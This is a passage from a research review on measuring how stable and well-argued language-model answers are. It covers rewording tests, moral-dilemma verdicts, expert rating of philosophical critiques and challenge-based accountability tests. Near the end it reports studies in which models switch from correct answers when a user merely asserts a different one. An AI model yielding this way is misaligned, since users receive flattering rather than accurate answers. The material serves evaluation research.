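| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.783 | 0.781 | 0.895 | 0.643 | 0.836 | 0.910 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.927 | 0.540 | 0.759 | 0.911 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.674 | 0.679 | 0.914 | 0.582 | 0.782 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.636 | 0.619 | 0.865 | 0.486 | 0.838 | 0.893 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.600 | 0.646 | 0.877 | 0.465 | 0.811 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.468 | 0.543 | 0.793 | 0.328 | 0.826 | 0.876 |
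| Phi-2 | 0.426 | 0.490 | 0.609 | 0.395 | 0.860 | 0.823 |

Local coherence is the share of neighbouring sentence pairs that a small language model does not flag as contradictory. Efficiency rewards correct answers that use few tokens. The last column, labelled "stability", compares the full text of the three responses.

Correctness and consistency had a correlation of 0.93 across the 28 combinations of model and question set. Coherence had no significant correlation with any other score, and Phi-2 had the lowest correctness but the highest coherence. These results weakly support scoring explanations separately from answers. A one-sentence response automatically gets full marks for coherence because it has no second sentence to contradict, so the measure favours models that explain little. The 28 observations also reuse the same models and questions, which makes the significance tests less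 reliable.

RQEval has seven sets of weights for combining the six scores, designed for uses such as medical triage or legal work. Six sets rank the models in the order shown in the table. The seventh, for small devices, gives half the weight to efficiency. It puts Gemini 2.5 Flash above DeepSeek-V3 (0.662 to 0.657) and Phi-2 above Qwen2.5 (0.460 to 0.459), but these margins are too small to mean much.

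The weights have little effect on the ranking because models that score well on one of correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency tend to score well on the others. Even the legal scheme, which gives coherence 35% of the weight, leaves the order unchanged. The models differ by only 0.10 on coherence, compared with 0.36 on correctness.

### When the scoring program causes the instability

An earlier version of RQEval gave quite different results because of two scoring errors, which Şenol and colleagues found when they reran their experiments. The program scored correctness by searching for the reference answer anywhere in the response, so "D" matched the *d* in "drastic" and "5" matched part of "25". It scored consistency by comparing whole responses, so "The answer is 30" and "5 × 6 = 30" counted as different answers, and any model that varied its phrasing scored close to zero.

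The corrected program extracts the final answer before making any comparison. The correction showed that much of the apparent independence of the scores had been measurement error. Consistency now correlated much more closely with correctness, and most of the differences between the weighting schemes' rankings disappeared.

Some errors probably remain. Any three yes-or-no answers include at least two that match, so consistency on StrategyQA should not fall below 1/3. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.287, so the program must have found no clear yes or no in some responses.

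GPT-4o mini's GSM8K score is also suspiciously low, at 55%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports 89% for the same model on 100 GSM8K problems when told to give its final answer in a fixed format. RQEval cut off most models' responses at 256 tokens and, when it found no answer marker, took the last number in the response. Scoring errors caused by these rules lower both correctness and consistency, so they may account for part of the 0.93 correlation.

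Crude scoring has exaggerated the effect of wording elsewhere too. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions with 12 differently worded sets of instructions. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% when the researchers scored it by the probability the model assigned to each option. The standard deviation was 0.28 with that method, but 0.005 when an LLM judge read the model's written answers. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's.

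### Steady averages and changing answers

An average score can stay steady while individual answers change, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 sets of instructions changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%.

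Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured these changes directly in 13 models, the strongest of them GPT-4.1. They set the models to respond as predictably as possible, so that differences would come from the wording. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rewordings. The researchers kept those that shared less than 80% of their words with the original, and that a judge model and a second program both accepted as equivalent. Their main measures are:

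| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Mismatch rate | Questions where the answer to the original wording differs from the most common answer across all wordings |
| Flip rate | Of the questions answered correctly in the original wording, the share where the most common answer is wrong |
| Best-case accuracy | Questions answered correctly in at least one wording |
| Reliable accuracy | Questions answered correctly in every wording |
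| Reliability gap | Best-case accuracy minus reliable accuracy |

When questions were reworded, overall accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but the mismatch rate reached 23%, and up to 47% of questions received conflicting results. GPT-3.5 answered 80.6% of the original GSM8K questions correctly. Using its most common answer across wordings raised its accuracy to 82.1% but changed its answer on 12.7% of the questions.

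Faghih and colleagues treat best-case accuracy as a sign of knowledge that a model has but can't always retrieve. That is reasonable for open-ended questions, whose answers are hard to guess. It would be misleading for yes-or-no questions, because guessing at random on each of five wordings would give at least one right answer for about 97% of questions.

Rewording also tends to lower scores, whereas chance alone would raise them about as often. On GSM8K, all 13 models had an average accuracy across the wordings that was 3.3 to 6.4 points below their accuracy on the original. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that most models did worse on reworded benchmark questions. The models may have memorised the originals. But faulty rewordings could also explain much of the drop, because human annotators in Faghih and colleagues' study confirmed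 only 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked, depending on the benchmark. The study's conclusions did not change under a stricter check with several judges.

The problem persists in stronger models that work as agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer service and general assistant tasks. Each agent tried each task five times, and its consistency was the average of

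(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, as does one that always fails, while four successes out of five score only 0.36. This is stricter than RQEval's formula, which would give 0.6 for the same five results. Consistency was low across all the models, even at a temperature of zero where the model allowed that setting. Some randomness remains at zero because, for example, servers round numbers differently under different loads.

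To score stability under rewording, Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. Models varied considerably in their sensitivity to wording, and the latest ones generally improved modestly. The ratio can miss changes that cancel out. If a model gets 60 of 100 tasks right in each wording, but only 40 are right in both, the ratio is still 1. RQEval's formula would give 40/60, or 0.67.

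### Questions without an answer key

When a factual question has one right answer and a model gives two different answers, at least one of them is wrong. When the question asks for an opinion, a change in the answer shows only that the opinion depends on how someone asks, which still matters to a researcher who wants to report a model's political views.

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared how consistently Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models answered different versions of factual questions and of questions about opinions and values. Their consistency score is the share of a question's versions that received the most common answer. It averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion and value questions. Paraphrasing had a mild effect, with scores of 0.938 and 0.888 respectively. Changing the order of the options had by far the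 largest effect, with scores of 0.485 and 0.328.

The scores for option order may understate a model's consistency. When the options are reordered, a model that sticks to the same option will look inconsistent if the program compares letters instead of the options themselves. The researchers say they tracked the correct option when there was one, but opinion questions have no correct option, so their scores may still have this problem.

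For moral questions, scores also need to be compared with how often a model changes its verdict when the question stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B decide who was at fault.

| Change | Verdicts that changed | Should the verdict change? |
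|---|---|---|
| None (same text, three runs) | 8.3% | No |
| Minor detail added, altered or removed | 7.5% | No |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% | Probably not |
| Added line of self-criticism, self-defence or other people's opinions | 10.8% | Sometimes |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% | No |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% | No |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of minor edits is within the models' ordinary randomness, but the two rates measure different things. The 8.3% is the share of dilemmas on which three runs were not unanimous, while the 7.5% is how often a single verdict after an edit differed from the majority of those runs. When disagreements are rare, one extra run without an edit would differ from the majority only about a third as often as three runs fail to agree, or roughly 3% of the time here. Minor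 edits may therefore have a real effect, though still a much smaller one than a new point of view.

The added lines are the hardest to score. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is new evidence, so a shift towards blame may be right. In another case, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. The researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him, although his actions had not changed.

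Newer models appear steadier when only the wording changes. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models each gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 reworded decision problems and found no reliable shift in the overall choices of four recent models. That test compared rates, so individual answers could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

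### Changes that should alter the answer

A stability test that only rewords questions rewards a model that ignores their details. Golsefid therefore included changes that make a problem unanswerable, in which case the model should say so instead of giving a number. An invented example is a problem in which someone removes 14 apples from a box of 10.

The strongest of the four models, o4-mini, scored 0.980 on the original problems and 0.965 on paraphrased ones. Phi-4 mini, a small model, scored 0.685 on the paraphrased problems. But Phi-4 mini recognised 47% of impossible premises, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini recognised only 7% to 8% and otherwise tended to calculate an answer. The instruction to return a number may have encouraged this, but the same three models recognised more than 90% of problems with missing information. GPT-4o mini judged the responses, and no human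 checked its verdicts.

Some moral verdicts should also change with the narrator. If each party to a quarrel tells the story, a model with a settled view should side with one narrator and against the other. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this on a small Gemma 4 model, before and after training it to write arguments that it rated highly itself. Training made the model more stable but not a better judge. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, its verdict changed 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But it still sided with both narrators in 44.0% of cases, down from 45.3%, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

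Explanations can also vary too little between questions. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 13 models respond to six moral dilemmas. An LLM judge sorted the explanations into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. It placed 86% in the top two stages, with little difference between dilemmas, whereas people tend to reason at different stages about different problems. The researchers conclude that the models repeat a fixed style of moral language. However, two different arguments can belong to the same stage, so the result doesn't show that the explanations themselves were the same.

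### The same answer for different reasons

A model can also keep its answer but change its reasons, which an evaluator who records only the answer will miss. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found this in LLM judges that checked whether outputs followed instructions. Their verdicts were more than 99% stable over repeated trials, but the evidence they cited varied widely, and on one check their reasons were only 71.9% stable.

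Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a measure for this, which they have yet to test:

explanation stability = 1 − average distance between pairs of explanations for the most common answer

To find the distance, a program splits each explanation into claims, and a language model estimates whether the matching claims imply each other. This should work better than comparing the text, as RQEval does. For example, "the hospital has sicker patients" and "the hospital has more patients" are nearly identical as text, but only the first explains the higher death rate. RQEval's high similarity scores, from 0.82 to 0.93, are therefore weak evidence that the models' reasons stayed the same.

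A model's explanations can differ between runs without any of them being wrong. In one run, it might say that hospitals admit sicker patients, and in another that clinics send their hardest cases to hospitals. Both reasons are sound and compatible. An evaluator can allow for this by scoring each explanation with the same rubric and reporting the individual scores. If a model answers "no" five times and its explanations score 2, 2, 0, 2 and 0 out of 2, its answer is stable, but two of its five explanations are wrong.

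## Scoring argumentative reasoning

The hospital question has a right answer, and an evaluator who knows it can tell a sound explanation from a mistaken one. Suppose instead that the hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, and someone asks a model which patient should get it. Thoughtful people disagree about this and there is no answer key, but an evaluator can still tell a good argument for a choice from a bad one.

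*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if nobody has the correct answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by weighing arguments. One example is whether humans have free will. The question of whether a chemical causes cancer may be hard, but it isn't conceptual, because scientists broadly agree on how to find out.

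Scoring the final answer to a conceptual question would mostly measure whether the model agrees with the person who wrote the answer key. Many existing tests have a similar limitation. According to *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), most evaluations of moral reasoning in AI measure what a model values, and far fewer measure whether it can reason from a moral principle to a verdict.

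### What makes an argument good

Philosophers had criteria for judging everyday arguments long before language models existed. In one widely used set, Trudy Govier calls an argument cogent if it meets three conditions. We can apply these to a model's argument that the younger patient should get the bed because she has more years ahead of her.

- **Acceptability:** it must be reasonable to believe the premises. This premise would fail if the younger patient had a terminal illness.
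- **Relevance:** the premises must bear on the conclusion. Years of life arguably do, but the patient's taste in music does not.
- **Grounds:** the premises must together give enough reason for the conclusion. Here they probably don't, because the younger patient might recover without the bed while the older one would die.

An argument that fails on relevance also fails on grounds, because irrelevant premises can't provide adequate grounds. But premises can be acceptable and relevant and still not support the conclusion well enough, which makes grounds the hardest condition to meet. Hitchcock (2014) describes a parallel set of criteria by Ralph Johnson and Tony Blair, in which each criterion has a matching fallacy: the irrelevant reason, the problematic premise and the hasty conclusion.

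Philosophers disagree about whether the premises of a good argument must be true or only acceptable. Allen (2013) quotes Govier's test for acceptability, which is whether it is reasonable for "the person to whom the argument is addressed" to accept the premises. Under this test, a premise can be true but unacceptable because the reader has no reason to believe it, or false but acceptable because all the reader's evidence supports it. An evaluator therefore has to check the facts to score truth and specify the audience to score acceptability.

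Govier's conditions apply to every argument in the same way. Douglas Walton, with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, instead catalogued common patterns of argument, which they call schemes. Each scheme has critical questions that can defeat an argument of that type. The argument about the younger patient could be an argument from consequences, since it recommends an action because of its good results. The critical questions for that scheme are how likely the results are, what evidence supports them, and whether the action would also have bad results. If the model had appealed to an expert's opinion instead, the questions would be about the expert's field, evidence and agreement with other experts. The objections a model has to answer therefore depend on the type of argument it makes.

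Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, combined many theories of argument quality into one system. Each argument receives 15 scores, with three for the main aspects, 11 for narrower dimensions and one overall rating.

| Aspect | Main question | Narrower dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (cogency) | Do the premises support the conclusion? | acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
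| Rhetoric (effectiveness) | Does the argument persuade its audience? | credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Dialectic (reasonableness) | Does the argument help to resolve the issue? | acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the argument as a whole |

The logical and dialectical dimensions share names but apply at different levels. An argument for the younger patient could have premises that are sufficient on their own but still be dialectically insufficient because it ignores the obvious objection that it discriminates by age. Rhetoric needs its own scores because an argument can be persuasive or sound without being both.

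### Rating critiques of a position

Cooper and colleagues' dataset is a more recent attempt to turn these ideas into scores. The paper is dated September 2025 but only appeared online in July 2026, so its results are for models that were already old by then. The dataset contains 442 positions, from sources such as books, blogs and students' philosophy essays, and 951 critiques that try to refute them. Language models wrote about half the critiques. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

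| Dimension | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique's own statements are true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader work out exactly what the critique means? |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument? |
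| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

Most of these scores measure quality, but a low score for "single issue" is not a fault, and the best score for "dead weight" is 0.

Centrality and strength scores have numerical meanings. Suppose that, according to a position, X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would establish Z, which makes Z 75% likely. If X is false, the probability of Z falls by a third, from 75% to 50%, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 0.33. A strength of 0.5 means the critique should halve a believer's confidence in the claims it attacks.

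The rubric also has rules for common difficulties. If a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading that is worst for the critique. An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers reject this", adds nothing to a critique's strength. Adding a bad argument to a good one usually lowers a critique's correctness but not its strength, since the good argument still works.

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone, which many philosophers since David Hume have considered impossible. It runs as follows:

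1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

The table shows how three experts rated two critiques of this argument, and how Claude Opus 4 rated the first of them.

| Critique | Rater | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 already contains an "ought" | Experts | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.05 |
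| Premise 1 already contains an "ought" | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Premise 2 is a moral claim | Experts | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The critique of premise 1 is fully central, because if that premise made a moral claim, the argument would not start from facts alone. But the critique has no strength, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. It could be true even if Bertie had no duty to marry anyone, just as "Tom believes the Earth is flat" can be true even though the Earth is round. The moral claim is in premise 2, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then Bertie ought to do what she thinks he ought to do.

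Opus 4 accepted the weak critique, reasoning that the content of the belief brings a moral claim into the premise. Cooper and colleagues list this as one of the model's largest errors and consider it fairly typical, since the model reached the wrong verdict with little reasoning. Worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

### Measuring agreement between raters

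Raters can agree about a critique and still give it very different scores for centrality and strength. Suppose the critique is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is a bad system because it fails a certain criterion. The criterion is unimportant. One rater reads the critique as an attack on approval voting as a whole, and gives it a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another reads it as an attack only on the claim that approval voting meets the criterion, and gives it a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1.

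Both raters think the critique does little damage, and multiplying each rater's two scores gives 0.1. The product estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so often that they compare only the products, but they kept the two separate scores to help raters think and understand one another.

They measure the disagreement between a model and an expert with the following formula, in which Δ is the difference between the two ratings and vertical bars mean that its sign is ignored:

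loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

A loss of 0 means perfect agreement. For the critique of premise 1, Opus 4's overall rating and product were each 0.9 higher than Emery Cooper's, and its correctness rating was 1 higher, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. If the expert rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, the formula uses only the clarity and overall ratings, with equal weight, because a rater can't judge the other qualities of a critique they don't understand.

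Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, and three colleagues each independently rated some of them. The table compares their ratings, and those of GPT-5, with Cooper's first ratings.

| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

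Since the weights add up to 1, two raters who differed by 0.139 on every score would have a loss of 0.139. GPT-5, the best model tested, agreed with Cooper less closely than the experts did, but the gap was not wide.

Absolute distances can be misleading, however, because they reward cautious ratings. By squared error, only a few frontier models did better than a program that gives every critique the dataset's average overall rating, a little above 0.3. The researchers therefore also checked whether models put two critiques of the same position in the right order, giving more weight to pairs that the expert had rated far apart. GPT-5 had an error of 0.080 on this measure, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, but the differences were generally small.

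The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Epoch AI describes the current score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are noisy, the researchers estimate that even an ideal rater would score only about 85. The best models were still well below that in August 2026, and the researchers loosely expected them to start approaching it about a year later. The current score is simpler than the earlier loss, but it uses only the overall rating, one of seven. A model could therefore do well without being able to tell whether a critique fails because it is peripheral or wrong.

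### Are arguments easier to rate than conclusions?

The dataset depends on the claim that judging philosophical arguments is less controversial than judging their conclusions. Cooper and colleagues point out that few of the great philosophical debates have been settled, yet opponents often agree on which arguments are important. Utilitarianism, for example, holds that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for everyone's welfare. Its supporters and critics can agree that cases in which it recommends something that seems wrong are a more central problem for it than puzzles about infinite amounts of welfare. They can also agree that these puzzles hardly matter if someone defends the theory only for a finite world.

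To test how much raters agree, four people rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions, and two more rated some of them. They first worked without seeing one another's ratings. Then they discussed their disagreements in writing and in seven to eight hours of meetings. They were told to change a rating only in response to a specific point, not merely because others disagreed.

The raters' initial scores had an average loss of between 0.081 and 0.127 against the group's final average, depending on the rater. After the discussions, this fell to between 0.058 and 0.069. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less on the scale from 0 to 1. In one case, the raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, which is the kind of result the claim predicts.

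Many of the raters' initial disagreements came from reading the texts differently or from different views about how much detail a critique needs. Raters also had to decide how much background knowledge to assume. For example, one position compares choosing an embryo that will be deaf with deafening a newborn. A critique rejects the comparison on the grounds that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. That view appeals to many people but faces well-known objections, and the critique's strength depends on whether the rater counts them.

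Three large disagreements remained at the end. One was about how to interpret a text, and another was about whether a critique raised anything new. In the latter case, the position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, which a supporter of such a policy has presumably already considered. The four overall ratings of this critique ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

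The last disagreement was about an intuition. The position was that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so it seems odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. The four raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

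The test supports a limited version of the claim, that experts who share a detailed rubric can rate philosophical arguments fairly consistently and can resolve many of their differences through discussion. It does not show that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions, because the raters did not rate the positions' conclusions on a similar scale. A direct comparison would have the same raters score both, first independently and then after discussion, and measure which ratings varied more. The agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than the agreement before it, since colleagues who talk for eight hours may converge for social reasons despite their instructions.

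The ratings also came from only six people, and Emery Cooper rated 946 of the original 951 critiques. Four of the six co-wrote the paper and had also written some of the positions and critiques. People who develop a rubric together may share assumptions that outsiders would reject. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

Intuitions are a more fundamental difficulty. According to the paper, people who accept a conclusion often find the intuitions behind it compelling, so a rater's views on freedom can affect the score for the critique about legs. Some positions rest entirely on a contested belief, such as that God exists, and a rater has to take a side to assess a critique that simply denies the belief. The raters found that such cases caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation, but raters with more varied beliefs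 might have found the opposite.

Another objection is that people and models may reward a persuasive style. The undated report *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examined 58 model-written and 42 human-written critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Qwen 3.6-27B, used as a judge without special training, gave the model-written critiques an average of 0.72 and the human-written ones 0.62. It rated 29% of the model-written critiques at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of the human-written ones. After the researchers trained it on the expert's ratings, it rated none of the critiques that high.

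The untrained judge may have mistaken fluent or confident writing for good reasoning. But the dataset includes, by design, model-written critiques that earlier judge models had overrated or disagreed about, so these were likely to mislead a judge whatever their style. Rewording the critiques barely changed the judge's ratings before or after training, so the exact wording probably didn't cause its mistakes. Features that survive rewording, such as a confident tone or a familiar line of attack, could still have misled it.

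Style could also bias the experts in the opposite direction. They rated most critiques without being told who had written them, but could often recognise a language model's writing. Most model-written critiques in the dataset are weak, and nearly all the long ones written by the researchers are strong. A rater who had learned this pattern might mark down a good critique because it read as if a model had written it. A judge trained on the ratings could learn the same bias.

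Surface features are also informative in Wachsmuth and colleagues' older collection of 320 arguments. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models turn 14 of the collection's dimensions into programs that score arguments without a judge. One program, written by GPT-5.5, checks for words such as "because", "however" and "evidence", and for insults and vague phrases. It identified the preferred argument in 81% of 94 pairs. The best of nine programs reached 91%, compared with 90% when GPT-5.5 read the arguments directly.

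These programs can't tell whether a premise is acceptable or sufficient, so a high score on this collection is weak evidence that a judge can. However, the result doesn't prove that the original raters were judging style, because people who give more reasons will write "because" more often. The models that wrote the programs may also have seen the collection in training. Wachsmuth et al. (2020) had already reported in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* that a length bias in the data limited what such experiments could establish.

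### Questioning a model about its own argument

An evaluator can also test an argument by challenging it and scoring the defence. In September 2026, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, did this with nine models and 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly preferable answer. Their procedure has four phases:

1. The model gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers separate the reasoning it produced before the verdict from the justification it presented to the user.
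2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main Walton scheme in each of these texts, and adapts the scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions, once in defence of its reasoning and once in defence of its justification.
4. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score each defence.

The judges score every answer on Govier's three conditions as not met, partially met or fully met. Then they score the defence as a whole on acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. A defence fails if it gets the lowest score on any of the three. The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and people reviewed the rest. Since 18.2% of scored defences failed, two judges who each failed that share at random would agree about 70% of the time.

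The judges also rate commitment stability, which is whether the model holds a steady position throughout the exchange. Henselmans and colleagues report this rating separately from the quality score because changing position can be a reasonable response to a good question.

| Model | Average score (0–1) | Defences that failed | Commitment stability (0–1) | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
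|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 0.90 | not available |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 0.81 | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 0.53 | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 0.91 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 0.72 | 66.5% |
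| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 0.62 | 58.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same average, but Claude's defences failed about 13 times as often. The separate scores explain why, by showing two differences that the average hides. Claude's claims scored higher for acceptability (about 0.95, compared with 0.77 for DeepSeek's), but its defences as a whole scored lower for sufficiency (0.26, compared with 0.55).

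Almost no defence failed on relevance, and few failed on acceptability. Most failures occurred because individual answers gave inadequate grounds or because the defence as a whole did not deal sufficiently with the questions. Defences with low and high scores for grounds were similar in length, with medians of 738 and 767 words, so length does not explain the low scores. Those with low scores did hedge more, using words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" about 13 times per thousand words, compared with about 9 times in the others.

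The figures for Llama and Claude, the two models that failed most often, should be read with some caution. Llama often ignored the required answer format, so the software divided its responses incorrectly, and the judges' scores partly reflect that error. Claude was also one of the two judges, but the other, GPT-5.4, failed Claude's defences for insufficiency about as often as Claude did.

Defences of a model's reasoning scored slightly higher than defences of the more polished justification that followed it, by at most 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. This held for every condition except the relevance of individual answers, where nearly all scores were close to the maximum. The comparison covers eight models and excludes GPT-5.4, because OpenAI encrypts its reasoning.

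Henselmans and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model may list more risks and trade-offs while working out its verdict than it includes in a reply to a user, and those details help it give adequate grounds. The other explanation is a flaw in the experiment. To ask about the reasoning, the researchers had to paste it back into the conversation, so the model could see both its reasoning and its justification, but it could see only the justification when defending the justification. Most models' reasoning was also 1.5 to 5 times as long as their justification.

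Length alone can't explain the result. GLM 5.1 had the longest reasoning relative to its justification but one of the smallest advantages, and Claude's reasoning was better defended than its justification despite being shorter. However, only summaries of Claude's and Gemini's reasoning were available. The researchers also did not test giving models similar extra material when defending the justification, so seeing both texts could still explain the advantage.

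A model's reasoning and justification used different argument schemes on between 20.5% (Gemini) and 42% (Llama) of dilemmas. The most common scheme, in about 72% of the reasoning and 67% of the justifications, was value-based practical reasoning, which recommends an action because it serves a goal that reflects some value. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications. A model might reason that it should keep a promise out of respect for a friend, then tell the user that breaking it would damage the friendship. An evaluator who read only the justifications would overestimate how often models reason from consequences.

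Some of these switches may come from inconsistent labelling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone classified the schemes, and many moral arguments mention both values and consequences, so it might have labelled the same text differently on a second reading. Having it label the same texts twice would provide a useful baseline. Even a real change of scheme would not show which of the two arguments led to the verdict, which is a question of faithfulness.

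### When changing position is a merit

The models rarely contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument. Only 2.1% of defences received the lowest score for commitment stability. In less stable defences, the model usually just added conditions to a claim after a question challenged it. Defences with low stability also tended to score badly on sufficiency (rank correlation 0.49), but the same judge gave both scores in one assessment, so a halo effect may explain part of the correlation.

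Walton and Erik Krabbe argued that a discussion is pointless if an arguer never retracts anything, however strong the objection, or avoids commitment whenever they are in difficulty. A good score for commitment stability would therefore distinguish justified concessions from evasive ones. Henselmans and colleagues' rubric records only that the model has narrowed its claim. They also searched the defences for phrases such as "you're right" and "on reflection", but 96.7% contained none, so the search did not help to separate the two kinds of concession.

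When questions have an answer key, it is easy to tell whether a model was right to change its answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and then challenged each answer with a conflicting one from another model. Whenever the first answer was wrong, the challenge gave the right one, so a model was right to change its answer only if its first answer was wrong. The table gives averages for the eight models, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 and are now old.

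| How the model saw the other answer | Switched from a right answer | Switched from a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a user's challenge with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21 points |
| As a user's bare assertion: "The answer should be …" | 76% | 93% | 17 points |
| Beside its own answer, with a request to choose | 31% | 56% | 25 points |

The models changed their answers most often when the challenge was an assertion with no reason given. The difference between the two rates is a better measure than either alone, because it shows how well a model distinguishes correct challenges from incorrect ones. By that measure, the models did best when they compared both answers side by side, without pressure from a user who disagreed.

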